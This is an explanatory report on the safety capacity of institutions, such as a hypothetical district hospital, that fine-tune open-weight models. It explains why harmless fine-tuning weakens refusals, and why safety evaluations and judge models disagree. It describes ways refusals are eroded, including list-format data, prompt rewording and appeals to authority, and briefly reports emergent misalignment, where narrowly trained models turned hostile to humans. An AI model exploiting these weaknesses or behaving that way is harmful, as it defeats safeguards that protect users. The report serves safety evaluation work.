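# Safety capacity of institutions that adapt open-weight models for local use

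## How an institution turns an open-weight model into a local service

An open-weight model is a language model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Hospitals, universities and ministries use open-weight models to run services on their own machines, and some first train the model further on their own field, language or records. This further training can weaken the safety behaviour that the developer trained into the model, and often only the institution is in a position to notice.

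The developer of a closed model can correct it on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

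The starting model is the exact released checkpoint, or saved set of weights (also called parameters), that an institution takes. It becomes an adapted model once the institution or its supplier has changed those weights. The adapting institution is the body that makes or commissions the change.

The example here is a hypothetical district hospital with two IT staff, where most patients speak a language with little text on the internet. The hospital wants an assistant that answers patients' questions about appointments, medicines and care after discharge. *RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots* (2025) describes a similar system that researchers built to collect patients' blood pressure readings, send them encouragement and answer their questions about hypertension.

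### What the hospital downloads

Most of the work of building a language model is done before the hospital receives it. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a useful example because the institute documented the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining, in which the model processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and learned to predict each from those before it. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers. Next, preference tuning trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well.

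Safety training mostly consists of some of the examples used in these later stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo recipe, which uses 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs, mostly for chat, mathematics and other ordinary tasks. One dataset in the safety category, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the instruction examples, or about half a percent.

The later stages of training have a large effect on safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to successive checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and had a second model judge the answers. On the SORRY-Bench test set, the judge labelled 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.0% after instruction tuning. The rate rose again with preference tuning and was 3.9% at the end of reinforcement learning.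 On another test set, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after instruction tuning and 9.8% at the end of reinforcement learning. Refusals therefore come from a late and comparatively small part of training, and even the developer's own later stages can weaken them.

A hospital could not repeat this work. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 high-end GPUs to produce their 32-billion-parameter model, including around 47 days to train the base model. They estimate the cost at $2.75 million, excluding research that might have changed the training recipe. A hospital starts from the finished model and is better off with the instruction-tuned version. A British team chose that version for a study of radiology reports, *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction* (2025), because its own fine-tuning dataset was small.

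### Why open weights, and how far they trail

Privacy is the usual reason for running a model locally. But Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* that US clinics can lawfully send patient data to a closed model if the vendor signs the right agreement. The clinic then depends on the vendor's data policies, prices and update schedule. Vendors routinely retire model versions within months, and the clinic then has to revalidate whatever it built on them. A downloaded model file stays the same for as long as the clinic keeps it, so a safety test of it stays valid.

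Nahm and colleagues compare a workstation priced at roughly $2,000 to $3,500 with cloud subscriptions at $30 to $60 per user per month. For a practice of four clinicians, two years of subscriptions cost about as much as the workstation. The comparison leaves out an important cost, the people who install, test and maintain the machine. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026), which covers a local model that staff at a German university hospital run for 322 users, describes local hosting as expensive in hardware and demanding in engineering and energy.

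For a district hospital, language may matter most. Many specialised medical models are trained on public collections such as PubMed and tested on multiple-choice exams. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) points out that neither resembles real clinical notes, and that researchers have studied clinical use in languages other than English too little. With access to the weights, the hospital or a nearby university can train the model on local text.

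Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed models, though the gap between the best of each is now short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

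These figures make the district hospital's position look better than it is, because the hospital cannot run the leading models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. The hospital needs a model that fits on one GPU. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that such models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It thought the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Clinical comparisons also suggest a lag. In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* (2026), commercial models gave the best answers to patients' questions after orthopaedic surgery.

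### Ways to adapt the model

Suppose the hospital chooses an instruction-tuned model with eight billion parameters. The hospital can change either the text the model receives or the model itself.

| Method | What the hospital does | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes standing instructions that precede every conversation | None |
| Retrieval | Finds passages in local documents and adds them to the question | None |
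| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on questions paired with good answers | Changes them, usually all |
| LoRA | Does the same training through small added matrices | Freezes the originals and adds a correction |
| Continued pretraining | Trains on plain text in the local language or field | Changes them, usually all |
| Quantization | Stores each weight with fewer bits | Rounds them, without training |

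A system prompt might tell the model to answer in the local language and to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency department. Retrieval would add passages from the hospital's own leaflets. Software commonly converts each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, observe that hospitals with limited IT resources struggle to build and maintain such systems.

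Many "local deployments" stop at this point. The model runs on the hospital's own server, with its weights unchanged from the developer's release. Prompts and documents can still alter its answers, but the hospital has done no further training that could change what the model refuses.

For supervised fine-tuning, the hospital might collect 3,000 patient questions with answers written by its nurses. For each question x and answer y, training adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token of the nurse's answer given the question and the tokens before it. This objective has no term for safety. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that adjusting every weight usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

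Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that expense. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is simple enough for the product of two thin matrices to represent it. They froze the original matrix W₀ and trained only the thin ones, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The hospital chooses a small number for the rank r, and the constant α sets the size of the correction. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the starting model until training begins.

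For a d × k weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts all d × k numbers, while LoRA at rank r adjusts r × (d + k). In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with eight billion parameters, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers and LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072, or 0.8% as many. For all of Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion LoRA parameters at rank 256, which works out to about 44 million at rank 16.

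Training few parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets when it was applied to all the model's weight matrices. Either method can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful.

LoRA has a practical advantage for safety because, if the hospital keeps B and A in a separate file, it can remove them and return to the starting model at once. It can also merge them into W, which Hu and colleagues recommend for speed. If a supplier delivers only the merged weights and doesn't name the starting model, the hospital has nothing to compare them against.

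Continued pretraining trains the model further on its original task, predicting the next token, using plain text in the local language. It suits a model that handles the language badly, but it needs far more text than 3,000 answers. LoRA performs worse than full training when a dataset exceeds what its small matrices can hold. A university or ministry is more likely to sponsor this work than a district hospital.

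Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits so that the model fits in the machine's memory. Eight billion parameters take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and four gigabytes at four bits. Nahm and colleagues estimate about five gigabytes in practice, which fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. A 14-billion-parameter model needs 10 to 12 gigabytes and a single consumer GPU. Their estimates are less reliable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token but normally keep all of them in memory. For example, they estimate 20 to 30 gigabytes for DeepSeek V3.2, but its more than 600 billion parameters would take over 300 gigabytes at four bits. Rounding the parameters can also reduce accuracy, so the institution needs to test the compressed version that patients will use.

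### From installation to daily use

The district hospital first gives the model a system prompt and the hospital's leaflets. The model's answers are correct but stilted, and older patients misread them, so the hospital commissions a university group to fine-tune the model with LoRA on the nurses' answers. The group merges the LoRA adapter into the model, quantizes the result to four bits and sends back one file, which the IT staff install on a workstation. Patients use the assistant through a tablet in the waiting room and later by phone.

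The developer tested the starting model but never saw the fine-tuned weights, the rounding, the prompt or the leaflets, and it will not see the conversations. The hospital may add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens questions and answers, but whoever runs the system can leave it out.

Safety behaviour here means anything the assistant does to avoid harm. It should refuse some requests, such as a question about how much of a common painkiller would be fatal. It should warn about bleeding when a patient on a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen. It should refer some questions to a professional, and do so immediately when someone describes stroke symptoms. It should also admit uncertainty when the leaflets do not cover a question, and protect private data, including any names left in the text used for fine-tuning. The unsafe-answer rates that Latif and colleagues measured concern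 help with harmful requests, so a model could do well on them and still omit the warning about ibuprofen.

### What it takes to check

Safety capacity is the staff, data, computing, information and authority an institution needs to test, repair and withdraw an adapted model. The district hospital needs people who know both medicine and the local language and have time to read answers. Its test data must include both routine and harmful requests in that language. It needs enough computing to run the same questions through the starting model and the adapted one, perhaps several times. It also needs information about which checkpoint the university group used, what the group trained it on and what the group changed afterwards. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm. Authority is the power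 to switch the assistant off, which the hospital may lack if a ministry supplied the assistant.

An institution is under-resourced for this purpose when it lacks any of the five. A shortage of computing power is the easiest to document. An essay from the US think tank Brookings cites a survey of African data scientists in which 1% had GPUs on their own premises and 95% relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools. One Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, cost the equivalent of 75% of annual GDP per head in Kenya. Sub-Saharan countries average 87 power cuts a year.

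Rich countries have shortages too. The British radiology team worked on one RTX 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020, and judged that most UK hospitals were unlikely to have even that. The German university hospital had considerable hardware but still concluded that no single university hospital could match the servers of a company such as OpenAI. Both cases concern computing power, which hospitals can buy fairly quickly if they have the money. Hospitals also need people who can evaluate a language model in a clinical setting, and even a famous hospital with many GPUs may employ none.

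## Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

The nurses' 3,000 answers about appointments, medicines and care after discharge contain nothing harmful. Training on such data, called benign fine-tuning, can still make a model more likely to help with fraud, malware or self-harm. Researchers disagree about why, and the explanation affects which data and training settings the hospital should worry about.

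### What the loss leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the nurses' answers. Written as a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible, the objective is:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. The outer sum runs over the N training pairs and the inner sum over the tokens of each answer.

This formula includes neither harmful requests nor refusals. Suppose two sets of weights predict the nurses' answers equally well, but only one makes the model refuse to explain how to forge a prescription. Both have the same loss, so nothing in the training favours the set that keeps the refusal.

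The loss does not reward harmful answers either. They become more likely as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for every request. A training step on one example z moves the weights a small distance, set by the learning rate η, in the direction that most reduces the loss ℓ(z) on that example. For any other example z′, the step changes the loss by approximately

ℓ(z′) before − ℓ(z′) after ≈ η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

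where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Let z′ be a harmful request paired with a helpful answer. If the two gradients point partly the same way, the product is positive, and a step that teaches the model a nurse's answer also makes the harmful answer slightly more likely. If the product is negative, the harmful answer becomes less likely. The formula therefore allows benign fine-tuning to weaken refusals, strengthen them or leave them alone.

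### The discovery, and the examples that do most damage

In practice, refusals usually weaken. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The models were Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm.

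The share of Llama's answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca, and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the difference. Some kinds of request, including those for malware and fraud, were consistently affected more than others. Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally made the damage worse.

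Qi and colleagues suggested that refusals might weaken because the model forgets its safety training, or because training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's refusals. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with none of their 520 harmful requests. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, its attack success rate (the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer) averaged 13.0% over five runs. The rate was 39.4% after training on 100 examples that asked for lists and 56.3% after training on 100 mathematics examples.

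These groups differ in subject as well as format, so He and colleagues also rewrote the answers to the random examples as lists. They left the questions unchanged, but the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is worrying for a hospital because discharge instructions are often written as numbered steps.

The list effect is better established than its explanation. He et al. found that the gradients of list examples pointed slightly towards those of harmful examples, with a cosine similarity of 0.05, compared with about −0.04 for random examples. They also suggested that training on lists might lead a model to start an answer with the number 1 instead of an apology.

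Researchers have since proposed many causes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides them into properties of the model, such as safety training that affects only the first tokens or a few parameters, and properties of the data, such as its similarity to the examples used in safety training.

### The first words of an answer

The suggestion about opening words has the most direct experimental support. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

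P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃ … | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a full harmful answer unlikely just by training the model to almost never begin one. If the model does begin one, the rest of the answer is about as likely as it was before safety training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%. The safety-trained and base models' predictions also differed far more for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones.

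If safety behaviour depends mostly on the first tokens of a response, limiting changes to the model's predictions for those tokens during fine-tuning should preserve it. The 2024 team tested this by adding a strong penalty for changing the predictions for the first five tokens and a weak one for the rest. Ordinary training on Samsum, a collection of chat summaries, raised Llama's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate rose to 3.2%, and the model's summaries were nearly as good as those from ordinary training.

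In the same experiment, Gemma relied on stock openings as heavily as Llama, beginning 96.7% of its answers to harmful requests with "I am unable". Yet ordinary training on Samsum raised attack success only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Shallow safety training may make a model vulnerable, but something else must determine whether a particular dataset does damage.

How far into an answer safety training reaches also depends on the developer's method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference tuning with a staged version. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version did.

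### Directions inside the model

Another group of explanations concerns activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The activations at each layer form a vector, and researchers can look for directions that correspond to behaviours. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests such directions by adding them to the activations for harmless requests. Each of three models trained with the paper's method had between four and six directions that individually caused strong refusal. If fine-tuning changes weights that produce or use such directions, refusals could weaken even though no training example concerns safety.

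A model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after harmless training data has weakened its refusals. *DataShield* (2026) compares activations before and after benign fine-tuning and finds that the two kinds of request remain clearly separable, while a measure of the model's tendency to comply increases. This suggests that the fine-tuning weakens the step from recognising a harmful request to declining it.

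If safety occupied its own region of a model, an institution could freeze that region and train the rest. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and extracted the main directions of the difference, which together span a subspace. If this subspace were specific to safety, the weight changes from harmful training should lie within it more than those from useful training do.

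The experiments found no separate set of directions that affected only harmful behavior. Restricting updates to their main directions preserved more of the training's effect than restricting them to random ones, whether the training used mathematics or harmful answers. When the researchers trained on a mixture that was 20% harmful and removed the same directions from the update, harmful answers and mathematical ability declined together. They also compared the main directions of different updates. In the standard safety-trained models, those from useful and harmful training overlapped the most. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped heavily.

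These results are evidence against the idea that a separate part of the model handles safety, but directions that trigger refusal could still exist. Such a direction can also serve other purposes, and it can account for too little of the total variation to appear in a comparison of the main directions. For the hospital, this means that no known set of weights can be frozen to protect refusals without impairing the model's ability to learn.

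### Safety routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. In this account, a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training teaches it to route those representations to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning leaves the representations largely intact but disrupts the route near the output.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca examples and measured attack success on the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study. They also measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. All figures are percentages.

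| Training | Llama: attack success | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

The jump from 6.2% to 75.4% after 100 harmless examples came from full fine-tuning, which the MMLU scores suggest was unusually destructive. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An institution would probably notice that its model had become useless. The LoRA results are more relevant to the hospital, whose 3,000 answers fall between the two sizes tested. With 5,000 examples, Llama lost only three points on MMLU, but its attack success rate rose about sevenfold. A hospital that checked only its model's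 accuracy could easily miss that increase.

Guo and colleagues measured the scores for typical refusal and compliance words at each layer to find where the change happened. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and finished higher. They also measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity increased 11.2 times, compared with 1.2 times for a control task of science questions.

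Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin between refusal and compliance. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because copying those activations would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had begun. Only a normalisation and one matrix multiplication separate the final layer from the scores for the next token.

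The ease of recovery is better evidence that the refusal signal survives, because a model that had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests should not recover so easily. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. Without further training, starting each answer with a fixed apology reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

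Guo and colleagues also tested the claim that the damage comes from examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful data. They used the ranking method of He and colleagues to choose the 100 Alpaca examples with the least resemblance. Attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. On an older model, He and colleagues had seen only 3.8% with their lowest-ranked Alpaca examples. Resemblance to harmful data therefore seems to affect how much safety is lost, but harmless data can do damage without it.

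### Forgetting, and answers the model would not have written

One of the original guesses was that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this guess more specific. It builds on the idea that a fine-tuned model tends to revert towards its pretrained state, because pretraining used vastly more data than safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues predicted that this would happen most with examples that produce large gradients, where the desired answer differs most from what the model would have said.

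Researchers selected 3,000 Dolly examples in different ways and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each selection. Qwen's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on random examples, and 5.8% after training on examples with gradients near the middle of the range. The three selections ranked in the same order for Llama. Training on the large-gradient examples also left both models' predictions closer to those of their pretrained versions.

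Many of these examples asked for a classification or a short factual answer, and the dataset supplied a few words where the model would have written several sentences. These format mismatches may connect forgetting with the effect of lists and mathematics, since all of them can push a model away from its usual way of answering. The evidence that training specifically reverses the earlier safety changes is weaker. Bach and colleagues found only modest correlations between large gradients and the direction back to the pretrained weights, and the correlations appeared in different parts of the two models. They call this analysis preliminary.

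### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Some harmless questions sound dangerous, and a safety-trained model may refuse them. Fine-tuning on good answers to such questions teaches the model to answer where it would have refused. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can also lead the model to answer requests that really are harmful.

Researchers built four datasets from the same 100 harmless questions and answers, varying only the wording of the questions to make the starting model more or less likely to refuse them. It initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each dataset with LoRA, then had a judge model score its answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The average scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Training on the original wording gave an average of 1.00,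 compared with 1.01 before training.

The share of harmless training questions that a model initially refused did not by itself predict how much training weakened its refusals. In another experiment, the starting model refused 91% of the questions in one harmless dataset and 94% in a second. After training, attacks succeeded 69% of the time with the first dataset and 5% with the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a superficial regularity in the second dataset, which let the model learn when to answer without changing its refusals more generally. They ran each version once, so small differences between their figures mean little.

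A hospital could meet these conditions by accident. For example, if the starting model keeps refusing to answer ordinary questions about the maximum dose of paracetamol, nurses might write answers to correct it. Those answers would be useful, but Wang and colleagues found this kind of example risky. They did not test medical data, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown.

This explanation does not easily fit some of the earlier results. A model rarely refuses ordinary Alpaca questions, so it has little refusal to unlearn, yet Guo and colleagues found that refusals weakened substantially after training on them. The training method partly explains the difference between the two groups' results. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which did far less damage than full fine-tuning with 100 examples in Guo and colleagues' experiments. LoRA still raised attack success there from 0% to 11.0%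 and 24.5% in two versions of Llama that had received extra safety training. Learning to answer questions it would have refused is probably one of several ways a model's refusals weaken.

### A model trained on its own answers

An experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) helps separate these explanations by testing whether the content of the training data causes the loss or fine-tuning alone is enough. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions from Dolly and Alpaca. They then trained the model on its own answers, using the same LoRA settings as for the original datasets, and repeated each run five times.

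After four passes of training on Dolly's original answers, which people had written, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed. When it was trained on its own answers to the same questions, it fulfilled far fewer. After one pass it was safer than before, and with more training it became only slightly less safe. The contrast was similar for the Alpaca questions, although an OpenAI model had written the original answers. Apparently, the original answers weakened refusals more because the model had not written them itself.

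A short calculation helps to explain the result. If a model's answers are random samples from its own probabilities, the average gradient at the start of training is zero:

Σ P(y | x) ∇log P(y | x) = Σ ∇P(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Individual samples still change the weights, but in no common direction. The nurses' answers do shift the weights in a common direction, because they differ consistently from what the model would have written.

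The experiment therefore favours the explanations based on unfamiliar answers, including forgetting and mismatched format, and counts against the idea that LoRA, quantization or the questions themselves are the main reason refusals weaken. It cannot show which feature of the unfamiliar answers matters. A model's own answers open with its usual words, so the result also fits the explanation based on first tokens. Those answers include any refusals the model would have given, so training on them would not teach it to answer questions it used to decline.

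Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but the links in the paper lead to the base versions. If they used the base versions, the models had much less safety training to lose. Someone should repeat the experiment on a larger model that reliably refuses at the start, and in languages other than English.

### How this differs from emergent misalignment

Harmful training data can cause a different problem, called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples in one narrow area begins to behave badly in unrelated areas. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) credits the finding to Betley and colleagues, whose models were trained only to write insecure code but then expressed hostility to humans and gave malicious advice.

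Gulati and Raval trained Gemma3-4B, which accepts images and text, on racially stereotyped answers to questions about photographs of faces. They then asked it general questions about other pictures. A judge model scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the average rose from about 1 to 71. On general questions without pictures, it reached 41. Training on a mixture with only 10% harmful examples raised the average for questions about pictures to 39. The paper gives the same figure for a separate experiment, so one of the two may be a copying error.

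Fine-tuning on harmless data appears to have a narrower effect than fine-tuning on harmful data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a Qwen model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained entirely on harmless data and the other entirely on harmful data. On questions about whether the model would put its own interests first, the original gave the desired answer 95.6% of the time, the harmlessly trained version 96.6% and the harmfully trained version 84.5%. The original refused 87% of harmful requests, the harmlessly trained version 79% and the harmfully trained version 62%. The drop from 87% to 79% could be due to chance, given the size of the test.

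## How the safety of an adapted model is measured, and why results disagree

The fall in refusals from 87% to 79% came from a test with 35 harmful requests. According to calculations in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the smallest change a test of this size can reliably detect is 11 to 23 percentage points, so a smaller loss of safety could easily be missed. Studies of fine-tuning disagree partly because some tests are small. Researchers also use different prompts, settings and judges, and many train each model only once.

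In a typical test, researchers choose a set of harmful prompts, give them to the adapted model under fixed settings, and have a judge model label each answer. The score is the share of answers with a particular label, such as compliance. Researchers also run the same test on the starting model so they can compare the two scores.

### Choosing the prompts

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier test sets into 44 categories and found that some categories had far more prompts than others. Fraud, for example, had roughly three times as many as self-harm. Their own test set has ten prompts in each category, 440 in all.

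The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its subject. The researchers rewrote each prompt in 20 ways and tested the new versions on eight models. Technical vocabulary raised every model's compliance rate, by 8 to 19 percentage points. An appeal to authority raised GPT-4o's compliance rate from 30% to 91%.

In SORRY-Bench's medical advice category, refusal counts as the safe result, but the district hospital wants its assistant to answer many such questions. If fine-tuning taught the model to answer all ten prompts in that category, its compliance rate could rise by up to 2.3 points without any loss of safety that matters to the hospital. Xie and colleagues expect users to leave out categories that do not suit them, and a hospital should do so before seeing the results.

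### Settings that change the score

The system prompt alone can halve the rate at which a model complies with harmful prompts. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Llama-3-8B complied with 22% of harmful prompts with no system prompt, 11% with one that asked it to be helpful, and 9% with one that also stressed safety. Chat formatting also affects some models. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from 14% to 44% without the markers that normally surround a user's message, though the rates for Llama-3 models hardly changed. A hospital that tests its adapted model with the wrong format might blame fine-tuning for unsafe answers caused by an error in its own software.

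Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which should make its answers repeatable, but in practice they can still vary. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests the machine is processing. A tiny difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer.

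*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of them, and the paper recommends collecting at least ten answers per prompt before deciding whether to deploy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. The hospital should test the model at the temperature it will use with patients.

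Many recent models can also reason at length before they answer, and operators often turn this off to save time. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a Qwen model fine-tuned on medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. The training data was deliberately bad, but the result means that a test with reasoning on is weak evidence of how safe a service is with reasoning off.

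### How far to trust a judge model

Xie and colleagues compared judges with people, who labelled about 7,000 answers as compliance or refusal. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the judge and the people agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

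A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task scored 0.81, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.79. The guard model Llama Guard 2 scored 0.39, and a simple search for stock refusal phrases scored 0.37. Llama-3-8B scored below zero when asked to reason before judging, because it often refused to deal with the harmful request.

With a kappa of 0.81, the judge would still disagree with people on about 35 of 440 answers, assuming it labelled the same share of answers as compliance as they did (30.4%). Chance agreement would then be 0.304² + 0.696² = 0.58, and a kappa of 0.81 would correspond to raw agreement of about 92%.

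The Mistral judge tended to misclassify bulleted lists as compliance, even when they contained nothing harmful, and harmful answers as refusals when they ended with a disclaimer. A model fine-tuned on numbered discharge instructions could therefore look less safe than it is.

Judges have more trouble with advice than with violence. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judge models assess answers that GPT-4o-mini had written. One group of questions asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two judges. These are the results for English:

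| Question for the judges | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Did it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |

Raw agreement can be 74% while alpha is near zero if most judges nearly always give the same label. If five judges called every answer safe and a sixth called every answer unsafe, they would agree in ten of their 15 pairings, or 67%, but no one could tell from their labels which answers were worse. Something similar happened here because Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it.

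The researchers also read one judge's verdicts closely and found that it detected what an answer contained more reliably than what it left out, such as a disclaimer. This is a serious weakness for a hospital, whose assistant might explain ibuprofen correctly but omit the warning about blood thinners. The study had no human labels, so it could measure how much judges disagreed but not which were right.

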